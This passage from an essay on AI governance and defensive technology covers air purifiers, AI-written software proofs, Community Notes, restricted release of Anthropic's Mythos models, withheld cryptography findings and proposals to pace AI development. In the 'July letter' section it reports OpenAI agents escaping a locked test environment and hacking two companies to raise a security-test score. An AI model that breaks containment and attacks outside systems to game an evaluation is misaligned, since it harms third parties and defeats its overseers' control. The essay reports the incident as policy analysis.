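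The equipment can be very simple. In 2020 the engineers Richard Corsi and Jim Rosenthal designed an air purifier that anyone can build, without a licence or a supplier's permission, by taping household filters to a box fan. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, found that it delivers 600 to 850 cubic feet of clean air a minute, enough to add five to seven air changes an hour in a classroom of 200 cubic metres.

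Far-ultraviolet lamps could clean air much faster than ventilation. Their light, usually at 222 nanometres, damages microbes but barely penetrates the outer layer of human skin. Manuela Buonanno and colleagues at Columbia University calculated in 2020 that light within the exposure limits of the time would inactivate 90% of airborne coronaviruses in about 8 minutes and 99.9% in about 25. In 2022 a British team led by Ewan Eadie tested the lamps in a room-sized chamber while continuously releasing bacteria. The lamps cut live airborne bacteria by 98%, which would otherwise have taken 184 extra air changes an hour. The lamps also produce some ozone, so rooms still need ventilation.

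The evidence that germicidal ultraviolet light prevents illness is weaker than the evidence that it kills microbes in a chamber. Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of ultraviolet units in the shared areas of four Australian care homes. The infection rate was 9% lower with the units on, a difference that chance could explain. A second analysis, of total infections per week, showed a clearer fall of 12%. Residents also catch infections in bedrooms and at close range, where units in shared areas do little.

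Small reductions can still stop an outbreak. Suppose each infected person infects R others, a share s of those infections happens in buildings with clean air, and the clean air prevents a fraction c of them. Each person then infects

R × (1 − s × c)

If s is 70% and c is 60%, an R of 1.5 falls to 0.87, and the disease dies out because each case produces fewer than one new case. An R of 6 falls only to about 3.5, so the disease keeps spreading.

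This arithmetic partly supports the sceptics. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because some technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to use for attack than to defend against. An attacker needs to succeed only once, while most of the world's buildings need clean air before the attack. That is a reason not to rely on clean air alone, but every reduction in R allows more time to produce vaccines and treatments.

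Open vaccine work has gone further than open medicine usually does. Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi, in Texas, developed the Covid vaccine Corbevax without patenting it. The Indian company Biological E manufactured it, and health workers gave it to tens of millions of people. In early 2022 the Cape Town company Afrigen, working with the World Health Organization, made a small batch of an mRNA vaccine from the published sequence of Moderna's vaccine, without Moderna's help, but the WHO declared the emergency over before Afrigen's version had completed trials. Like open model weights, a published vaccine recipe lets other people start work, but they still need a factory to produce the vaccine.

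### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Developers usually look for crashes by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs. Fuzzing can't cover every case, because there are about 10⁴⁸ possible inputs of just 20 bytes, far more than any computer could try. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof that covers every possible input. It used to be very slow, and engineers spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel.

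In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had done this for 123 open-source libraries, which are shared code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the work as an answer to AI that can easily find and exploit bugs. The team took 239 existing fuzz-test programs and turned the intended outcome of each into a precise statement that the program will finish normally, without a crash or memory error. Claude then wrote the proofs, and a small program called Rocq checked them. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

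The proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes on a simplified model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V processor, running one thread at a time. They don't show that the libraries are free of other bugs. A program can finish normally and still give someone's medical records to a stranger if its specification doesn't forbid it.

The checker is the important part for the distribution of power. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI invents nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof. A hospital therefore doesn't have to trust Anthropic to benefit from a proof written by Anthropic's model. Anyone with the code and the proof can check the proof, which will still be valid if Anthropic withdraws the model. Few products of a closed model leave users so independent of the model's owner. But Anthropic chose which libraries to verify and is publishing only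 part of the material.

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* suggests that security might eventually stop depending on a race to patch the next flaw, though Galois sells formal verification and so has a commercial reason to be hopeful. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* is more cautious. It treats widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk choice for verification and recommends other measures that scale to larger programs. Browsers and operating systems have tens of millions of lines, so for years most software will depend on people finding and fixing flaws one at a time.

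### Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X, lets users attach corrections or context to misleading posts. Volunteers write the notes and rate one another's, and an algorithm decides which ones everyone sees. A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp win every time. X instead predicts how user u will rate note n with the formula

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

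where μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous the user is, and fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the user and the note, which the algorithm infers from patterns in the ratings. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's own helpfulness. If one camp loves a note and the other hates it, viewpoint explains the ratings and iₙ stays near zero. If both camps find it helpful, viewpoint can't explain that, so iₙ rises. X generally shows a note once iₙ reaches about 0.4.

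The notes that pass are usually accurate. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, checked a sample of 205 notes about Covid vaccines and judged 97% accurate. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared posts that received notes with similar posts that didn't, and found that a note cut later reposts by about 46%, but cut reposts over a post's whole life by only about 12%. This implies that roughly three-quarters of the reposts would have happened before the note appeared. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no significant fall in engagement with misleading posts when X introduced the system, and also blamed the delay. More than 90% of proposed notes never appear, often because the two camps don't agree.

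Community Notes moves some power from X to its users. No employee picks the notes, and X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the algorithm and check whether the company has tampered with the results. X can still change the algorithm or close the programme at any time. Since 2025 X has also let AI programs propose notes, which should reduce the delay before notes appear, but people still rate them.

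### Anthropic's restricted Mythos models

Air filters, proofs and notes are of little use to an attacker, so nobody has much reason to restrict them. But an AI that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it did not release the model to the public, but offered it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing.

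| Stage | Who got access | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| April, Mythos Preview | 11 named partners and over 40 other organisations | Defensive work; up to $100 million in free credits, with prices of $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written |
| June, expansion | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries | Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements |
| November, Mythos 5.2 | Security teams and life scientists who apply and pass vetting | Prices from $8 and $40; Anthropic keeps data for 30 days by default |

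Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven partners. Nine are large technology companies: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network supplier Cisco, and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, the only nonprofit. The June group included power, water and healthcare organisations. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most partners' code could affect more than 100 million people.

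Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reported that Anthropic and its partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws in important software by late spring. Simon Willison, a programmer who doesn't work for Anthropic, thought the company was justified in restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers. He expected such abilities to spread before long and thought the industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

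The programme has since become a regular part of how Anthropic sells its models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company still offers one model in two versions, and the public version, Fable 5.2, has stronger safeguards. In September, OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and likewise limited the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

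### The withheld cryptography findings

In December the two companies went further and withheld knowledge as well as a tool. On 2 December three US bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice, the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information.

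Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had promptly informed the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They advise everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption that rests on different mathematics and should resist quantum computers. Both plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than previously planned.

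Withholding the details does less harm here than it would with an ordinary software flaw, which a maintainer must locate before fixing. A bank can adopt the new encryption without knowing what is wrong with the old. But most organisations can't replace everything at once, and they would like to know what to replace first. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has said which standards are affected, or whether the weaknesses break them or only undermine some of their assumptions. Without those details, rumours spread, including one that banks were days or weeks from being exposed.

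The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the "private holding" of two laboratories and the officials they consult. This is more serious because those officials include the NSA, which protects American systems but also intercepts foreign communications. An unpublished weakness could help it do so until other countries have switched encryption. There's no evidence that the agency is using the findings this way, but foreign governments still have to take American officials' word for how urgent the problem is.

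Paoletto (2026) reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, including the two laboratories, backed the government's call for a faster switch. The timing is fairly lucky. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), welcomed AI that is good at breaking codes because the world was already moving to new algorithms and could test them properly first. But Green was writing about a publicly available capability. Outside researchers can learn from the possible weaknesses in post-quantum algorithms that Anthropic published, but not from the findings it withheld.

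### Whether a head start protects everyone

The best argument for restricted release is that most people benefit from a repair without having the tool that made it possible. If Microsoft or the maintainers of Linux use Mythos to fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. Restricted release can therefore spread protection widely while access to the model stays concentrated.

How much protection defensive technology spreads depends on how quickly people fix the flaws it finds. In the six months to October, Anthropic's scans of important software turned up more than 29,000 possible flaws, but reviewers could check only about 6,000. At that rate, checking the other 23,000 would take almost two more years, even if the models found nothing new. The best open-weight model is only six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, so the head start is too short to clear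 the backlog. The backlog somewhat overstates the danger, because many of the possible flaws may be harmless and reviewers can start with the most serious.

Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, reported in May that Anthropic already saw checking, disclosing and patching flaws as the new bottleneck. Project Glasswing's launch budget was better suited to the old bottleneck, finding flaws. It included up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. More money for maintainers would probably have protected more people than some of the credits. In October Anthropic also began offering free scans to open-source projects that ask for them, which will find more flaws for the same maintainers to fix.

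The gatekeeper objection is strongest where partners compete with organisations outside the programme. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security services, and a small rival without Mythos couldn't offer customers the same quality of search. Anthropic also decides when the public gets access. On 2 June it wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. It may have finished its safeguards that week, but nobody outside the company had the authority to check. The partners could lose access too, since export controls later that month cut off Mythos 5 as well.

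Selling the tool gives Anthropic a temporary record of many defenders' weak points. By default it keeps customers' prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, and for a security team these may describe unfixed flaws in a power grid or a bank. It does this to catch misuse, which is a good reason, and some customers with existing exemptions can remain exempt. Anthropic is also developing a version that stores the data on the customer's own systems, but it is not ready yet.

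Anthropic has accepted one useful check on how it discloses flaws in open-source software. After logging a flaw, it can publish a hash, a string of characters computed from the flaw's description. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but changing even one letter of the description would produce a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can confirm that they match. Anthropic never removes a hash from the public list, so outsiders can see how long it took to disclose each flaw after publishing its hash (Anthropic, 2026). The list can't reveal flaws that Anthropic leaves off it, and there is no similar check yet on decisions about who gets access.

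### Wide access as the better defence

Accelerationists reply that defenders outnumber attackers and mostly lack the tools, so giving everyone the best AI would help defenders more than attackers. The best figure for their case comes from Anthropic, which thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced security tools. By June it had admitted or invited roughly 200, at most 0.1% of that number. In August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports. A small hospital that can't get the best tools during those months has reason to feel excluded.

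The accelerationists are right about new software. Developers who can search a program for flaws before releasing it can fix them before any user is exposed, so the more developers who can do this, the better. Their case is weaker for software already in use, because an attacker can exploit a flaw the day it is found, while the defender has to confirm it, write a fix and persuade thousands of users to install the update. Releasing the strongest model to everyone on the same day would therefore move the world from the fourth row of the table towards the fifth.

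*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats the key question for such dual-use tools as whether people can put the defensive uses in place before the harmful ones spread. It adds that institutions may not keep pace if AI speeds up its own research. Maintainers and hospital IT departments would then fall further behind, which would strengthen the case for restriction and increase the power of whoever imposes it.

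Each head start is temporary, but the companies keep renewing them. Restricting Mythos Preview became less useful as open-weight models caught up, but by October Anthropic had newer models that were also restricted. If this continues, most defenders will always get tools that are six months old, and a few companies will always decide who gets the current ones. Each model could have a published deadline for opening its defensive abilities, which the developer could extend only by giving evidence to an independent body. This would keep much of the protection and leave the developer with less discretion.

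## Proposals to slow AI down and who would enforce them

Slower progress at the frontier would give defenders more time to fix flaws without anyone having to restrict access to the newest models. But someone would have to enforce a slowdown, and accelerationists and d/acc supporters both fear the power this would give the enforcer. Buterin has tried to design a pause that no government could use against its rivals. In 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both argued for limits on the pace of development, but they have been much vaguer than Buterin about enforcement.

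### A weekly signature for AI chips

In his January 2025 essay, Buterin proposed that the world should be able to cut its available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He prefers liability rules and would turn to this "soft pause" only if he became convinced those rules were too weak. The cut would apply to industrial AI hardware but not to home computers, which is one reason he doesn't aim for 100%.

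The scheme relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. It could work like this:

1. Manufacturers build a small security chip into every industrial AI processor. It can recognise the signatures of three international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties.
2. Every week, each body signs the same short message, such as "AI hardware may run in week 37".
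3. Data-centre owners download the three signatures, and the security chips check them.
4. If any signature is missing, the processors stop.

The message doesn't name a particular device, so signatures that work in Texas also work in Inner Mongolia. Buterin calls this "all-or-nothing" in a passage quoted in Coinspeaker's *Ethereum Co-founder Vitalik Buterin Cites Dangers of AI, Shares Solution*. The three bodies could still cheat by sending the week's signatures privately to a friendly government. To prevent that, Buterin suggests also having the security chip require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures are on a blockchain, where everyone can copy them. Under this system, officials could not have switched off Anthropic's Fable 5 in June without switching off its competitors too.

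Frontier training compute is growing about 4.5-fold a year, so a 90% cut would undo about a year and a half of growth, and a 99% cut would undo three years. If researchers kept improving their algorithms, reducing the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, they would make up for a 90% cut in about two years. They would probably take longer, though, with only a tenth of the computers for experiments.

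### Equal treatment with unequal effects

Any one of the three bodies could stop the world's AI data centres by failing to sign, whether deliberately or by accident. If each has a 1% chance every week of failing to sign because of a strike, a hack or a political quarrel, the chance of a full year without a shutdown is 0.99¹⁵⁶, or about 21%. Requiring only two of the three signatures would raise it to over 98%, but two allied bodies could then keep the chips running over the third's objections.

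A deliberate refusal is more worrying. American companies own far more AI compute than Chinese ones, so a body under Beijing's influence could do more damage to American work by refusing to sign, and might demand something in return for its signature. A refusal would stop work in every country, including the one behind it, but a country with little to lose could still threaten one.

AI processors made before the scheme began would lack the security chip. If the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling every year and every new processor had the chip, the old processors would make up about a tenth of the total after two years and about a hundredth after four. A pause before then would leave a lot of compute running, most of it American-owned. Governments could order owners to switch off their old processors, but Buterin prefers hardware controls because it is easier to exempt the army from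 a legal order.

Somebody would also have to make manufacturers install the device. That might be feasible for most Western chips, because TSMC makes nearly all of them, but SMIC in China makes Huawei's. Coinlive reports that one critic called the plan naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it was daunting but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult. He is right, but it is still unclear who would stop a country that refused.

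### Eight years or four

In his March 2026 debate with Verdon, Buterin said he wasn't against artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), but that reaching it in eight years would be safer than in four, according to a report by the news service PANews on Coinlive. He added that more computing power can't speed up the kinds of progress that take account of people and their circumstances. As an example of unbalanced acceleration, he pointed to homelessness in the same city where others were building advanced technology.

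A delay could also change the balance of power. Suppose general AI requires a ten-thousandfold increase in capability. If that takes four years, capability grows tenfold a year, and a leader with a four-month lead is 10^(1/3), or about 2.2, times as capable as the follower. If it takes eight years, capability grows about 3.2-fold a year, and the same lead makes the leader only about 1.5 times as capable. But if the follower also did everything at half speed, its lag would grow to eight months and the ratio would still be 2.2. During a slowdown, staff would probably keep changing jobs and researchers would keep publishing, so I'd expect the ratio to fall between 1.5 and 2.2.

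That July, Verdon told Hsu he opposed slowing down because China would cheat and today's leaders would stay in place. He and Buterin are much closer on openness. Both favour open source and want people to own hardware they can rely on. According to a16z crypto's chapter list, about eighteen minutes of the debate covered open source, open hardware and local AI, and eight covered whether AI should slow down.

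Open hardware might make Buterin's pause more practical. China would have no reason to put an American security chip in its data centres unless its engineers could check that the chip had no back door. A chip that only checks signatures can be simple and slow, so it is one of the few kinds that people might be able to inspect properly. But owners couldn't override such a chip, which conflicts with the right to compute that Verdon wants. Exempting home computers avoids that conflict for individuals but not for companies.

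### The July letter

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a security test. Sam Altman said OpenAI had paused its training in response. "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," he said on a podcast, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

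A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic. By 2 August there were 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate one.

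OpenAI endorsed the idea. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, alongside other laboratories and the open-source community. Accelerationists could point out that the same government had forced Fable 5 offline six weeks earlier on evidence it didn't publish.

The signatories deferred decisions about the pace and how to enforce it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing from a pause. Pacing means going faster when institutions are ready and slower when they aren't, but he complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice. He expects governments to try pacing soon anyway, and to adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

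### An accelerationist case for going slower

Some arguments for pacing come from people who don't want AI to arrive later. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) sums up his view as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a military saying about haste.

Whether the slogan is true depends on how much time developers lose to accidents. A developer that works 10% more slowly loses 36.5 days of progress a year, so it gains time overall only if its caution prevents more than 36.5 days of stoppages a year. OpenAI paused training in July and again in September, when another agent escaped, and the export controls took Fable 5 off the market for 19 days.

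If slower work is faster in the end, each developer can set its own pace out of self-interest, and nobody needs to enforce anything. Followers could ignore the advice and accept more accidents. A developer doesn't bear all the harm its accidents cause; in July, some of the harm fell on Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Self-interest would therefore produce less caution than everyone else would want. Liability, Buterin's preferred remedy, could correct some of that without putting anyone in charge of the pace, so accelerationists have good reason to take it seriously.

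### Limits based on perplexity

Pachocki had urged "extreme caution" in September and said he expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). On 22 November he suggested how they might measure the pace. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's own figures for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that a model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

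perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. The part inside the outer brackets, including the minus sign, is the model's loss, which carries the same information. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

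Pachocki proposed that developers commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They wouldn't train past a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Laboratories would agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. They also accepted much of the accelerationists' premise, writing that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power".

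In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. OpenAI argued that rules have to be shared because cautious companies otherwise fall behind, and said that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

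### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed Pachocki's idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures but gave three reasons why loss alone would make a poor limit.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149, so the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first even though it is the weaker model.

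Developers could also make their loss look worse without weakening their models. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". If one token in 200 of ordinary text contains that letter, and the model gives each such token a probability of one in a billion, its perplexity would rise by about a tenth. The model could still do nearly everything it could before. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still think a simple limit would be better than none and could be one part of a better system.

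Kaplan's remaining objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from its developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also wants developers to track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

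Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that ability among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35–75%). A limit on perplexity alone would therefore cut the speed of progress by about half at most. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models, especially if a limit made companies put all their effort into other methods.

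Kaplan's measures would cover more of what matters, but outsiders would find them harder to check. For example, inspectors could test the ability to escape monitoring only with extensive access to an unreleased model. On 30 November, Amodei had proposed a way to provide such access. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the five principles he wants in federal law include giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. Another is a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei suggested 60–90 days for the law, while Anthropic voluntarily adopted 14 days and delayed pretraining its own next model by at least six weeks.

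### Who could refuse, and what happens to followers

| Proposal | Who sets the pace | Who could refuse | What happens to followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's signatures | Three international bodies, each with a veto | A country that makes chips without the device | They stop with everyone else, unless they have old chips |
| The July letter | Undecided, with Washington leading the preparations | Foreign developers, at least | Undecided |
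| Rao's case | Each developer | Anyone | They may go faster at their own risk |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | The laboratories jointly | Any laboratory | They catch up to the limit, then must prove their safeguards |
| Kaplan's added measures | The laboratories | Any laboratory | The same, but stronger reinforcement learning would count against the limit |
| Amodei's waiting period | Congress | Foreign developers | Those outside the law gain some time |

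A common limit would help followers at first. If the leaders slowed to 52% of their former speed and the followers didn't slow at all, the best open-weight model would close its three-month gap in about six months. It would probably take longer, because followers make part of their progress by copying the leaders and would have less to copy. Still, this contradicts Verdon's prediction that a slowdown would keep today's leaders in place.

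His prediction becomes more plausible once everyone has reached the limit. To go further, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Developers of open-weight models can't guarantee this as developers of closed models can, because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. A strict test could therefore keep open models permanently below the limit while closed ones moved past it. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) calls for minimal extra regulation of most developers and of open-source models at around that year's level of ability, but this would not protect later, more capable open models from stricter rules.

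The leading laboratories could also keep their position during a pause by adding chips. If laboratories stopped training for a year but everyone kept adding chips as fast as in 2025, OpenAI's share of the world's compute would be a third larger when training resumed. Even Buterin's pause would not prevent this unless governments also restricted chip purchases, because it switches chips off without changing who owns them.

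### Cheating and incumbents

The accelerationist objection about cheating can be put as a game between two laboratories, A and B. Each pair of numbers gives A's payoff and then B's:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Axios sees the AI laboratories as facing a prisoner's dilemma. Two laboratories both do better if both slow down, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing stops being worthwhile only if the probability of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than 1, the gain from racing. If inspectors catch one cheat in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10, which is more than twice the best prize in the game. A voluntary promise carries no penalty. Good inspection would require letting outsiders into every large data centre, including military ones. Whoever ran the inspections would learn every developer's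 secrets and could decide who was allowed to continue.

On this view, a weak agreement mainly restrains the people least likely to misuse AI, because they are the most likely to keep it, and lets the least honest developer take the lead. Strengthening the agreement would create the central authority that Hsu and Verdon warned about.

Agreements can sometimes hold without a central authority because the parties expect to deal with each other again. If each laboratory would respond to cheating by racing from then on, slowing down is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is at least one in three. Trade agreements and ceasefires often work this way. But agreements to slow AI down are meant for a time when AI may be improving itself, and a laboratory that cheated successfully even once might then gain so large a lead that there would be no next round. Voluntary agreements are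 therefore most likely to hold while the stakes are still moderate.

The other half of the objection is that the leading laboratories would agree on the limits among themselves, using measures they proposed, and would employ most of the people able to say whether safeguards were adequate. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the calls for pacing may be sincere but adds that extra time would be strategically useful to frontier laboratories. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced his plan. Many things move a share price, but investors evidently didn't see the plan as a serious threat to profits.

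O'Callahan (2026), who signed the July letter and defended it in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, replies that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. I have no reason to doubt him, but sincere people can still write rules that protect their employers. A better reply is that a simple common limit would hurt the leading developers, because open models would soon offer the same abilities at a lower price. Whether a limit entrenches the leaders therefore depends on what a developer has to do to go past it, and who judges whether the developer has done enough. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would let a citizens' assembly independent of both laboratories and governments decide the pace. This would remove the companies' conflict of interest, but governments would still have to enforce the assembly's decisions.

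China is the hardest part of the problem. Amodei thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, but he considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

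Such a deal would depend on each side being able to see what the other was doing. Epoch AI's study of Horinger gives some idea of what satellite images can reveal, although the top of its estimated range was about four times the bottom. Inspectors could probably spot a huge new data centre in such images, but they couldn't tell whether an existing one was serving customers or training a model the agreement banned.

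## Racing ahead so that the right people hold the lead

Some people who fear advanced AI doubt that rivals would keep an agreement to slow down. They want the most careful company, or the most trustworthy country, to get ahead and use its lead to make AI safe. The plan calls for speed now and caution later, so accelerationists and safety researchers can each support half of it. It also deliberately concentrates power, in the hope of choosing who gets it.

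### Plan C and SURA

In November 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander defended this approach in *Against SURA*, an essay on LessWrong. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", his name for a strategy he opposes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his account of what its supporters want:

- A company that takes the dangers of AI seriously should stop developing it, even if competitors carry on.
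- Employees who take them seriously should quit, including those who work on safety.
- A country that takes them seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if other countries race ahead.

Alexander prefers Plan A, a pause that companies and governments all accept. He thinks it probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance of a good outcome therefore depends on Plan C, his label for what people do without a global pause. SURA would damage Plan C. If a careful company with a two-month lead stops for good, a careless one takes the lead two months later, and the employees who might have restrained the careful company have already left.

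Buterin, who opposes Plan C, breaks it into four steps. Each depends on something that may not be true:

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Careful companies race and widen their lead over careless ones | A lead can grow faster than rivals copy it away |
| Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies pause together | They can recognise that moment, and they trust one another |
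| They put all their effort into making one AI safe | They can solve the problem in the time the lead gives them, without also making the AI more capable |
| They release it at the last moment before careless companies catch up | It protects people from the unsafe AI that others build later, and its makers don't use it to rule |

The last step matters most for the distribution of power. Releasing one safe AI doesn't stop another company from releasing an unsafe one a month later. If defence is easy, as d/acc supporters hope, the safe AI could help everyone protect themselves. Otherwise, somebody has to stop the other companies. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company intends to race, pause to do safety research and then gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive action meant to remove the danger. An action that decisive would probably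 give whoever took it power over every other developer.

### Why a careful company might need a lead

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker gives a more ordinary defence of the lead in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026). He argues that companies can reduce the risk by monitoring their models more closely and delaying when something looks wrong. Both take money and time that a company with a lead and some market power can spare, but one in a close race can't. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker promises that his views are independent.

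This reverses the usual accelerationist argument, because competition becomes the reason companies take risks. Decker's argument is plausible, but it shows only that a lead makes it easier for a company to be cautious. The company could instead use its lead to increase profits or get further ahead.

The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander has attacked a weak version of stopping. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving proposes that a company stop training more capable models, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume if nobody follows. A company with a three-month lead that paused for one month would still be about two months ahead. Plan C would also use up the lead eventually, so the disagreement is partly about when to use it. Irving would use some of it earlier for a chance that others will join the pause, while Alexander would save it for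 the most dangerous period.

Mowshowitz accepts Alexander's point that Plan C may be needed and considers it the strongest in the essay. But he expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even Plan C, and he thinks people who quit and explain why do raise the alarm.

### What happens if every group trusts itself

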